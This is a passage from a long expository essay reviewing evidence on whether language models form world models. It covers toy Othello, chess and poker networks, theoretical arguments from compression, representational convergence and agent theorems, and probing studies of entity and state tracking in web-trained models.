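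| Random games in training | Illegal moves, no language pretraining (median of seven, %) | Illegal moves, after language pretraining (median of seven, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2 | 70.3 |
| 20,000 | 31.7 | 35.8 |
| 200,000 | 16.9 | 24.4 |
| 2 million | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Full set | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Even after two million games, the typical network broke the rules about one time in ten. The researchers used default training settings throughout, so fewer games probably also meant fewer training steps, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that web-trained models have good world models of subjects that people seldom write about. The amount of data is much less of an obstacle for subjects that people write about a great deal, such as arithmetic or popular programming languages.

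The right-hand column shows that language pretraining made all seven kinds of model worse with 200,000 games and five of them worse with two million. This doesn't support the idea that a web-trained model needs less data on each subject because it can borrow from what it has learned about others. But this was a hard test of borrowing, because the networks used a special vocabulary of 60 tokens for the 60 squares and so may have had no way to connect a square with anything they had read about board games. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights in LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two of the largest kinds, and left the rest fixed.

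Yuan and Søgaard's main new argument for world models comes from a test that used only the versions of their networks without language pretraining, so the study is not evidence that web-trained models represent the Othello board. They looked for a linear map that would turn one network's activations into another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of networks ranged from 69% to 97%. (The abstract mentions accuracy of up to 99%, but the highest figure in the tables is 97.2%.) The networks in this test were trained on 20,000 games, and on random games they chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time.

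The similarity test therefore varied the architecture but did not test the effect of learning from human language. It is also only indirect evidence about whether networks represent the board, since two networks could have similar activations because both track the latest moves and how far the game has gone. The move test did include language-pretrained models, and it shows that they can learn to play legally when given enough games, but not how they do it.

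### Several games in one network

A web-trained model learns about chess, cooking and contract law in the same training run. These subjects might compete for a limited number of parameters, which would count against the claim that language models typically form world models. They might also share mechanisms, which would support the claim. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied this on a small scale by training networks on two games at once.

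The researchers invented variants of Othello. In NoMidFlip, a move that traps a row of discs flips only the two at the ends of the row. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and players may move next to any disc of their own colour. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares shuffled. Each mixed network had eight layers and learned from 40 million games, half from each of two versions of Othello, with no labels identifying the version.

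Training on a second game made the networks' predictions only slightly worse. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 matches the true probabilities, every network scored above 0.98, and the networks trained on both games scored about half a percentage point lower than those trained on one.

The networks also shared their representation of the board between games. A direction that a probe had found for ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as well as a direction found for that game. The Othello and Iago directions had an average similarity of only 0.03. After a suitable rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way. On Trott's configurational axis, the two board representations have the same shape but different orientations.

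Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. After these openings, the network kept information about both boards, and a small circuit in its fourth and fifth layers affected which rules it applied. On average, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games went to the ordinary Othello moves. Steering the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

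DelFlank is so permissive that only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal Othello after ten moves. A long sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such sequences, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, so the network did not keep track of the DelFlank board where doing so had almost never helped it predict.

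These results make it less likely that a network must give up one world model to learn another. But Chawla and colleagues gave each game its own 20 million examples, so the games competed for space in the network but not for data. They tested only pairs of games, in equal proportions, at one network size. All the games also used the same eight-by-eight board, which makes sharing much easier than it would be between subjects as different as chess and contract law.

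### Hidden cards

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board completely. Most text is different. A story may mention that someone left the house without saying whether she locked the door, and a good predictor has to allow for both possibilities. Let h be the text so far and z a possible state of the world. The probability of the next token x is then

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) p(z | h).

For Othello, p(z | h) is 1 for the actual board and 0 for every other, so only one term remains. When part of the state is hidden, an ideal predictor has to assign probability to many states and update those probabilities as new evidence arrives. This is harder to learn, and a network may get little feedback if the text never reveals the hidden state. But different documents often describe the same events, so one may state what another leaves out.

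Poker is a natural test because players see only some of the cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, generated more than two million hands of six-player Texas hold'em and trained an 87-million-parameter network on the written records. They removed some tokens from each record, left a marker in each gap, and trained the network to supply the missing tokens at the end, rather than using ordinary next-token prediction.

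A probe with one hidden layer identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98% accuracy, while a linear probe reached about 80%. This resembles the Othello result, except that the cards that determine the rank appear in the text. The more powerful probe may have computed some of the ranks itself from the network's record of those cards.

The researchers then hid all the private cards except the first player's and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulation results, and so accounted for about a third of the variation. But the visible cards alone reveal a good deal about the chance of winning, because a hand such as a pair of aces is strong whatever the other players hold. An estimate that changed appropriately when an opponent raised the bet would be evidence of a belief about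 the hidden cards.

The information about winning chances was also strongest in the first few layers and faded later. In Othello and chess, by contrast, information about the board became clearer towards the middle of the network, as expected if the network had to compute it. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what is relevant to the prediction, which is possible. But they report no interventions and no comparison with an untrained network, so the experiment is weak evidence that a network represents information missing from its input.

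### Text that is wrong

Every move in Othello-GPT's training data was legal, but the web text that language models learn from contains all kinds of errors. A network that learns to predict these errors might end up with no consistent picture of a subject. The amount of damage seems to depend on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the share of probability that went to the correct solution,

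share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that his error generator could produce, about 12 per problem on average. This sum matters because a network that merely copied the proportions in its training data would divide half the probability among many errors. The correct solution would then beat any single error, although the network had no preference for the truth.

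When the errors were random, a network of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. Networks with 26 million parameters or fewer split the probability about evenly. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got only 48.8%, even in the 86-million-parameter network. A related experiment with networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters had similar results. At the largest size, the correct solution got 56.6% with random errors and 49.3% with a consistent false rule. One false rule of a different kind got slightly less probability than the correct solution, so consistency may not be the only thing that matters.

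When the errors were consistent, the networks mostly preferred the more common rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, smaller networks preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. This is worrying for subjects on which a misconception is more common than the truth. But a consistent misconception is a set of rules, and MetaOthello suggests that a network can learn two sets of rules side by side. False text may therefore be less likely to prevent a network from forming a world model than to make it use a false one.

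A network might also learn which texts are reliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on short sequences of two statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality. Both statements were true in 99% of the sequences, and the answers were random in the rest. The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second answer when the first was false.

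The researchers also made a partial check on Llama 3 8B, a web-trained model, and found that false sentences in the prompt made a correct answer less likely. They caution that real falsehoods are not random and that real facts, unlike those in their toy world, are logically connected. Krestnikov's results suggest that the task was considerably easier because the errors were random.

Karvonen's chess networks also learned to estimate players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, a probe classed 99.4% of them as played by weak players, and the 16-layer network scored only 16.7% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised the score to 43.2%, so the network could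 evidently choose better moves than it had been predicting. A language model's wrong answer may likewise reflect the kind of author it is imitating, so behavioural tests alone can underestimate its world model.

### Differences that remain untested

Karvonen's work does the most to narrow the gap between toy and web-trained models, because its results don't depend on random data. MetaOthello reduces the concern that a web-trained model has many subjects to learn, but it covers only two games, while a web-trained model learns thousands of subjects. The poker study does little to resolve the problem of hidden states.

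None of these experiments includes the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers and then reward answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Automatic checks might encourage a more accurate world model, since a program that fails its tests gets no reward however plausible it looks. Human approval might instead encourage answers that merely sound right. The closest toy evidence comes from Vafa and colleagues, who retrained Othello networks for new tasks and got mixed results.

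The experiments also all concern subjects with definite right answers. A researcher can say exactly what is on square E6 of a game board, but not whether a marriage is happy or a government is losing support. It isn't clear what state a probe should look for in cases like the last two, so researchers can't build the usual kind of toy model to test them.

Even for the differences that researchers have tested, results for each one alone may not predict the effect of several together. A network that can learn from human data when it has 16 million games, and from two sets of rules when it has 20 million games of each, might fail when data are scarce, rules conflict and half the state is hidden. Training on web data often involves all of these difficulties at once.

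The toy studies are also not independent samples. They mostly use transformers, games with fixed rules and very many examples, and later researchers often chose their games because the Othello experiments had worked. If the successes depend on those shared conditions, a success with another board game would add little to what Othello already shows about how language models handle the subjects people discuss with chatbots.

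## Theoretical arguments that prediction usually produces world models

If something about prediction itself made world models likely, researchers could draw conclusions about language models in general without a representative sample of them, just as nobody has to survey triangles to know that their angles add up to 180 degrees. People have offered three arguments of this kind, based on compression, on the similarity between large models, and on theorems about agents that pursue goals. Such an argument might establish a universal claim, which covers every network trained on prediction, or a conditional one, which covers networks that meet stated assumptions. Or it might only make the conclusion plausible, without guaranteeing it under any stated conditions.

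### Predicting as compressing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that language models develop abstract models of the world from language alone. Melanie Mitchell reports this in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* and calls it speculation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, by Millière and Buckner, gives a reason to expect something similar, drawing on the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who treats training text as evidence about the causes that produced it. The web is full of contradictions, but a single document usually reflects one author's fairly consistent point of view. The most efficient way to encode the document may therefore be to work out the author's grammar, beliefs and intentions. Similarly, many passages about physical events might lead a network to represent causes and some everyday physics.

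The argument has four premises:

1. Training a network to predict text amounts to training it to compress text.
2. The shortest way to encode a large body of text is to model whatever produced it.
3. Training leads networks to the shortest encoding, or close to it.
4. What produced the text includes the world that the text is about.

Premise 1 is sound. If a network gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, a suitable code can store that word in 3 bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. If a better network gives it a probability of 1/2, one bit is enough. But anyone who wants to read the compressed text also needs the network M, so the full cost is

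L(M) − Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where L(M) is the length of a description of M. Ordinary training reduces only the sum. Developers fix the network's size in advance, and a large collection of special rules costs nothing extra as long as it fits.

Millière and Buckner illustrate premise 2 with the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, which they say is more efficient to encode as a list of primes than to memorize. For such a short list, this depends on what the network has already learned. Memorizing seven numbers between 1 and 20 takes about 30 bits (7 × log₂ 20), less than four letters of ordinary computer text, and a program for finding primes would normally be longer. But a network that already has the concept of a prime, because many other texts use it, can reuse it with few additional bits. The premise is therefore most convincing for subjects on which a great deal of text depends.

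The hidden causes that Andreas lists are facts about authors, which makes premise 4 less secure. A network that models an author's beliefs can predict that author's text well whether or not the beliefs are true. Krestnikov's networks, for example, showed no bias toward correct solutions when the errors in their training data followed one consistent rule.

Mitchell's doubts bear on premise 3. She guesses that people have to form abstract models because their working memory, processing speed and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing. A large network can store an enormous number of specific rules, so it may be under much less pressure to replace them with something simpler.

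### What is cheap for a transformer

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied a case in which the source of the data has a very short description. A semiautomaton, such as the counter on a row of five squares, follows a rule

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

which gives each new state q from the previous state and the latest input σ. The obvious way to follow 100 moves is to make 100 updates one after another, but a transformer with fewer than 100 layers cannot do that in a single pass. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of moves.

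They proved that such shortcuts always exist. Each move is a function from squares to squares, and two of these functions combine into one. A network can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 moves (2⁷ = 128). For a counter on a row of squares, an even shallower method finds the last time the counter was at an end of the row and adds up the moves since then. In a network the researchers trained on this task, some attention heads picked out the most recent visit to each end, as this method requires.

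Transformers also learn shortcuts in practice. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs labeled with the correct state after each input. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 networks was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

One of the 19 was parity, which has two states, one for an odd number of ones so far and one for an even number. Its rule is about as short as a rule can be, since the state changes on a one and otherwise stays the same. The transformers seem instead to have counted all the ones and then looked up whether the total was odd. About half the digits in training were ones, so a string of 100 digits almost never contained as many as 80. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones, accuracy fell, and the transformers did worse on counts that had been rare in training. They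 also failed on longer strings. LSTMs, an older type of network that updates its state one step at a time, made no errors in these tests. Transformers did as well once the researchers trained them to write out intermediate states and to attend mostly to recent states.

The parity result is a counterexample to premise 3. The source has no running total, but a network learned to compute one because transformers can do many things in parallel more easily than a few things in sequence. How easy a computation is for a network depends on the network's architecture as well as on the length of the computation's description.

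However, the result does not show that shortcuts and world models are incompatible. Liu and colleagues stress that a shortcut can be a valid way to compute the state, and Othello-GPT also has to compute its board in parallel. A defender could weaken premise 2 to say that good prediction requires the network to compute the state of the source, by whatever method. The parity experiment can't test this version because the researchers gave the networks the states during training. In a related experiment, they gave only partial information, such as whether a counter on a row of nine squares was at either end. Transformers predicted this information with at least 99.6% accuracy on all five such tasks, which is hard to do without tracking the state in some way. But when the researchers revealed the full state at only a few random positions, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution,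 while LSTMs still found one. Web text may present a similar difficulty, since writers rarely describe a whole situation.

The compression argument therefore makes world models plausible, especially for subjects that a lot of text depends on. To turn it into a conditional claim, we would have to specify when a model of the source is easier for a transformer to learn than the available shortcuts.

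### Convergence between models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, all sufficiently capable models will end up with much the same representation of the world, so there is little need to test language models one by one.

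Huh and colleagues measure similarity by comparing neighbours. They give the same n items to models A and B and find the k items whose activations are closest to those of each item i. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is 1 if the models agree completely. To compare a vision model with a language model, they show photographs from Wikipedia to one and the captions to the other.

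Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, and more detailed captions increased the similarity. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

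Huh and colleagues offer three hypotheses to explain convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, increasingly so as they grow. The third, if true, would answer Mitchell's worry that large networks have room for endless special rules.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. In this world, each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one piece of text, so either of them identifies the event completely. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its representation f ends up satisfying

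⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where the left side measures the similarity of observations a and b, P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together, and c is a constant. Because pictures and text are one-to-one labels for the same events, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities.

This result depends on a condition that ordinary text doesn't meet. The caption "a dog on a lawn", for example, fits many different scenes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The result also concerns contrastive learners, whereas language models learn by next-token prediction. Even in the idealised world, the networks learn which events tend to occur together, which is much less than learning the rules by which one state leads to another. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis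 on World Models* (2026), researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have barely begun to study it in representations of how actions change states.

### What survives of the evidence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Measures of the overall similarity between two representations give positive scores even when the representations are unrelated. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width of the network and n is the number of items, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer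 networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled the items so that, for instance, captions no longer matched their photographs, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only the similarity above the shuffled result. The trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models largely disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart the neighbours were. The evidence from Huh and colleagues' main measure, which compares neighbours, therefore holds up best.

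But the agreement between vision and language models may reflect only broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) measured agreement as the collection of items grew. Agreement between vision and language models about an item's single nearest neighbour fell by a factor of 50, while agreement between models of the same kind fell by a factor of two at most. In a small collection, a photograph of a dog might have only one other dog near it, so two models will agree if both can tell dogs from cars. In a large collection, they also have to agree about which of thousands of dogs is most similar.

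Even close similarity between models would not show that they represent the world accurately. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello networks, for example, had similar activations although they often produced illegal moves. Language models train on overlapping collections of text, so they could all learn the same error from it. Vision and language models are more independent, but people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so their training data could still share a bias.

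Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models does not settle what the models represent. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case it is sometimes mistaken, or it might represent "a dog or a poorly lit horse", in which case it is always right. Two models could share this state under either interpretation. To choose between them, researchers must find out how the rest of the system uses the state, as the Othello researchers did with their interventions. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts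 that representations are similar but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

The convergence argument thus supports a conditional claim about an idealised world, and that claim is plausible at best for actual language models. The argument is also of little help with subjects such as the state of an Othello board, where knowing roughly which positions resemble each other would not be enough to choose a legal move.

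### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents, which are systems that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The result doesn't depend on similarity between models or on which solution needs the fewest resources. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s of the environment leads to state s′. Such a model describes the rules of the environment, whereas the probes in the Othello experiments read only its current state.

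They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and always responds to the same goal and history in the same way. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and n is the goal depth. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If all this holds and n is greater than 1, one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

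|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door jams on one push in five, and a robot has to push it ten times. Before it starts, the robot must bet that the door will jam either at most r times or more than r times. If r is 1, "more than once" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. If r is 2, "at most twice" is better, with a 68% chance. An ideal robot therefore switches bets when r reaches 2, and two jams in ten pushes gives an estimated jam probability of 0.2. A less capable robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has some error.

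Suppose a robot is at least 80% as successful as an ideal one, so that δ = 0.2. If it can handle goals of depth 11, the error is at most √(0.32/8) = 0.2, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. For depth 251, the error is at most √(0.32/200) = 0.04, and the estimate must lie between 0.16 and 0.24. Handling long goals therefore requires fairly accurate knowledge of the door. But for a fault that occurs once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 251 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so a robot this capable could still be unaware that the fault exists.

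Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version in which the agent only has to do well on average and may randomize its choices. Suppose one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that wins 67.5% of the time, which is 10% less often than the best possible agent, must be choosing the better bet 85% of the time, so its choices still show which bet is better.

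### Whether language models meet the assumptions

A network trained only to predict text is not an agent in this sense. Richens and colleagues also proved that no useful estimate can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. That result does not rule out recovering estimates from a network trained only to predict the next token, because such an agent reveals only which action is best, whereas the network has to give probabilities. A network that perfectly predicted a written record of door pushes would give "jammed" a probability of 0.2, which could be read directly from its output. However, little of what people write records states and actions as completely as that.

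Web-trained models with further training on long tasks are closer to the agents in the theorem. For these models, the environment is the bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. In the real world, rules and prices change, some actions can't be undone, and an agent rarely sees everything that matters.

Several researchers have relaxed the assumption that the agent sees the full state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, do so for environments that can be reset repeatedly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that may choose at random, if δ is below one half, and that might not see the state at all. This result is weaker than it sounds because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so an ideal agent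 has to know the probabilities to pick the right bet, after which it can act at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it need not know the underlying world to be optimal.

Nayebi reaches a similar limit by a different argument. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations for every goal up to a given depth, so no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A model's success at long programming tasks is therefore a reason to expect it to know how programs behave, but not to expect it to know how crops grow. Consistent with this, *From Word to World* (2025) reports strong evidence that language models can simulate text-based environments, but also that their robustness depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the relevant behaviour the training data cover.

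The theorem applies to all the agents it describes. For web-trained models, it implies only that, to the extent that a model can achieve varied, long goals in some environment, its behaviour contains accurate information about how that environment works. Showing that most models meet this condition for most subjects would again require testing a sample of them.

### Recoverable and used

Even where the condition holds, the network may not contain the kind of world model the Othello researchers found. The ideal robot's bets could be listed on a card, with "more than r" for r = 0 or 1 and "at most r" for r from 2 to 10. Anyone could work out from the card that the door jams about one time in five. But nothing on the card represents a door or a probability, so a robot that read its answers from the card would not be using a representation of either.

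Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a world model, but they acknowledge that they do not prove the agent uses the model to plan. They point out that the policy depends on the network's activations, so the information must be in the activations too. But it might be spread out so that no simple probe could read it, in which case the network would not meet even the weakest of the four grades.

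A card can hold the answers to eleven bets about one door, but Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no actual network could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles them all must use a more compact method, and a reusable model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is the compression argument again, and the parity networks show that the compact method may not be the one a person would expect.

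## What has been found in web-trained models

The theoretical arguments make world models likely under some conditions, but they do not show which subjects a particular language model has a world model of. Researchers have to examine the model to find out. If they have its parameters, they can probe and edit its activations, as in the Othello experiments. Otherwise they can only give it tasks and study its answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private, so evidence about the internals of web-trained models comes mostly from older models that anyone can download and from Anthropic's studies of its own models.

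### Maps of places and times

Jacob Andreas ranks world models by the questions they can be used to answer, and Melanie Mitchell applies this scale to language models in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorized answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can show what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell thinks language models have something like maps, and perhaps something like orreries when they follow who is doing what in a story. She knew of little evidence that they have detailed causal simulators.

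Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found one such map in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They used linear probes to find directions in its activations for longitude, latitude and particular historical periods, as Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). This puts places and times in the lowest of the four grades, decodable, which is fairly easy to reach here. Mitchell points out that such maps arise from simple counts of which words occur together, presumably because people tend to mention neighbouring towns in the same texts.

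An intervention can show that a model uses a representation. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English, another language or a photograph. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. The model therefore used an internal representation of the bridge, but representing one landmark is much simpler than modeling how a situation changes.

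### Objects in boxes

The closest thing to an Othello board in ordinary English is a short text about objects being moved around. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, then describes changes that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Google and Meta have since superseded them.

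If a model kept a running record of what every box held, probes should be able to find each object's location at the end of the text. Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes on CodeLlama, one for each object in their dataset, to predict which box held it. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Another 100 probes predicted only whether each object was in the box queried in the last sentence, and were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model evidently works out one box's contents when that box is queried, without keeping a full record beforehand.

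The model also does not seem to replay the changes in order at that point. If it did, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such progression and concluded that the model gathers the relevant phrases from the text in parallel.

Othello-GPT does keep track of the full board, and the networks probably differ because they have to predict different things. The legal moves in Othello can depend on any part of the board, so a network that doesn't track all of it makes worse predictions at every step. Predicting the next word of a story seldom requires knowing where every object is. Tang and colleagues also suspect that their texts are easy to search, because the text names the affected object each time something changes.

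A person with the text in front of them might also wait for the question, so waiting is not in itself a defect. But these models handle removals poorly. When a text removes a jar from Box 2, the model attaches a sort of tag to the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name a jar in any box, not just Box 2. Erasing the tag from the word "jar" in CodeLlama's early layers made the model name the removed object again, but erasing the corresponding signal from the box number did not.

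In the original dataset, each object exists only once, so a removed object is nowhere and the tag always helps. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the tag should mislead.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
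| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It helped less in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The first situation is ambiguous, since a reader might take "Box 0" for a slip and remove the hat from Box 3. The second is not ambiguous in this way. Removing something from one box should leave the contents of another unchanged, so these models are not coherent, although they do use what they represent. The larger model did better in all three situations, so today's much stronger models may not share the fault.

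Researchers have a better understanding of how these models look up an object that hasn't moved. Some attention heads find the earlier mention of the box and pass on its place in the list, such as "third", and later heads fetch the object from that place. Tang and colleagues found that models handle putting an object into a box in much the same way. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues applied this idea to what characters in a story believe. They tested their account with interventions, so it describes information that the model uses. However, Tang and colleagues note that this line of work did not study operations that change an object's state.

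Transformers can also combine changes through their layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025; a different Li from the Othello study) trained models further on sequences that repeatedly reorder a set of objects, and found that the models combined the steps in parallel, much as Liu and colleagues had proved possible. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that such work shows the machinery exists, but not that it emerges from training on natural language or that models use it to understand stories. The paper reports that entity tracking appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and exceeds human performance on naturalistic narratives. This result is compatible with the errors about boxes, because few stories contain two objects with the same name and remove only one of them.

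### When each change depends on the one before

Searching the text for the latest mention of an object works if that mention settles its state. It is not enough if each change depends on the result of the previous one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates these cases with a test called StateBench, in which a model reads a series of changes to several variables and has to give their final values. There are four levels:

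- A variable keeps its original value, as with a constant.
- A new value replaces the old one, as in x = 4 and later x = 2.
- The new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5.
- Two variables swap values.

The second level requires only finding the last line that sets x, but the fourth requires tracing x's current value back through every swap that affected it.

The tests covered four models from autumn 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two levels. On the other two levels, they got worse as the sequences grew longer, and fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The models had to write out the final values themselves, so chance was close to zero.

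This is the most direct evidence about coherence in current models, but it is easy to overinterpret. The failures show that the models apply the rule less reliably than a short program would. They do not show that the models lack the rule, since few people could follow thousands of swaps in their heads even though they understand what a swap is. They also do not show that the models would fail on the short sequences that make up most practical tasks.

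The harder StateBench problems have a great many steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many Python functions in an existing test of code understanding do too, so the hard levels are not just artificial puzzles. Many other functions in that test have very few such steps.

Architecture may explain part of the difficulty. Small transformers trained directly on StateBench problems did not completely learn the swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Small Gated DeltaNet networks, which update a stored state at each step, were trained the same way and learned the swaps perfectly at those lengths, but made errors on longer sequences.

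Two open seven-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and a variant that combines a transformer with Gated DeltaNet, were about 90% accurate when new values replaced old ones, but at chance on swaps of every length. Open models also did much better on the same sequence when it was written in a format borrowed from an existing test of long texts than when it was written as changes to named spreadsheet cells. A model that turned both descriptions into the same internal state should have done about equally well on both once it had read them correctly.

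### One representation, several answers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, is the most detailed recent work on the internals of commercial models. Anthropic also published a shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

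The method looks for directions in the activations that tend to make the model produce a given word, either at once or later on. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer and the same or a later token t′. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second, and E is an average over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Nobody trains this method on correct answers, so it avoids the worry that a powerful probe might do the work itself.

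In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus.

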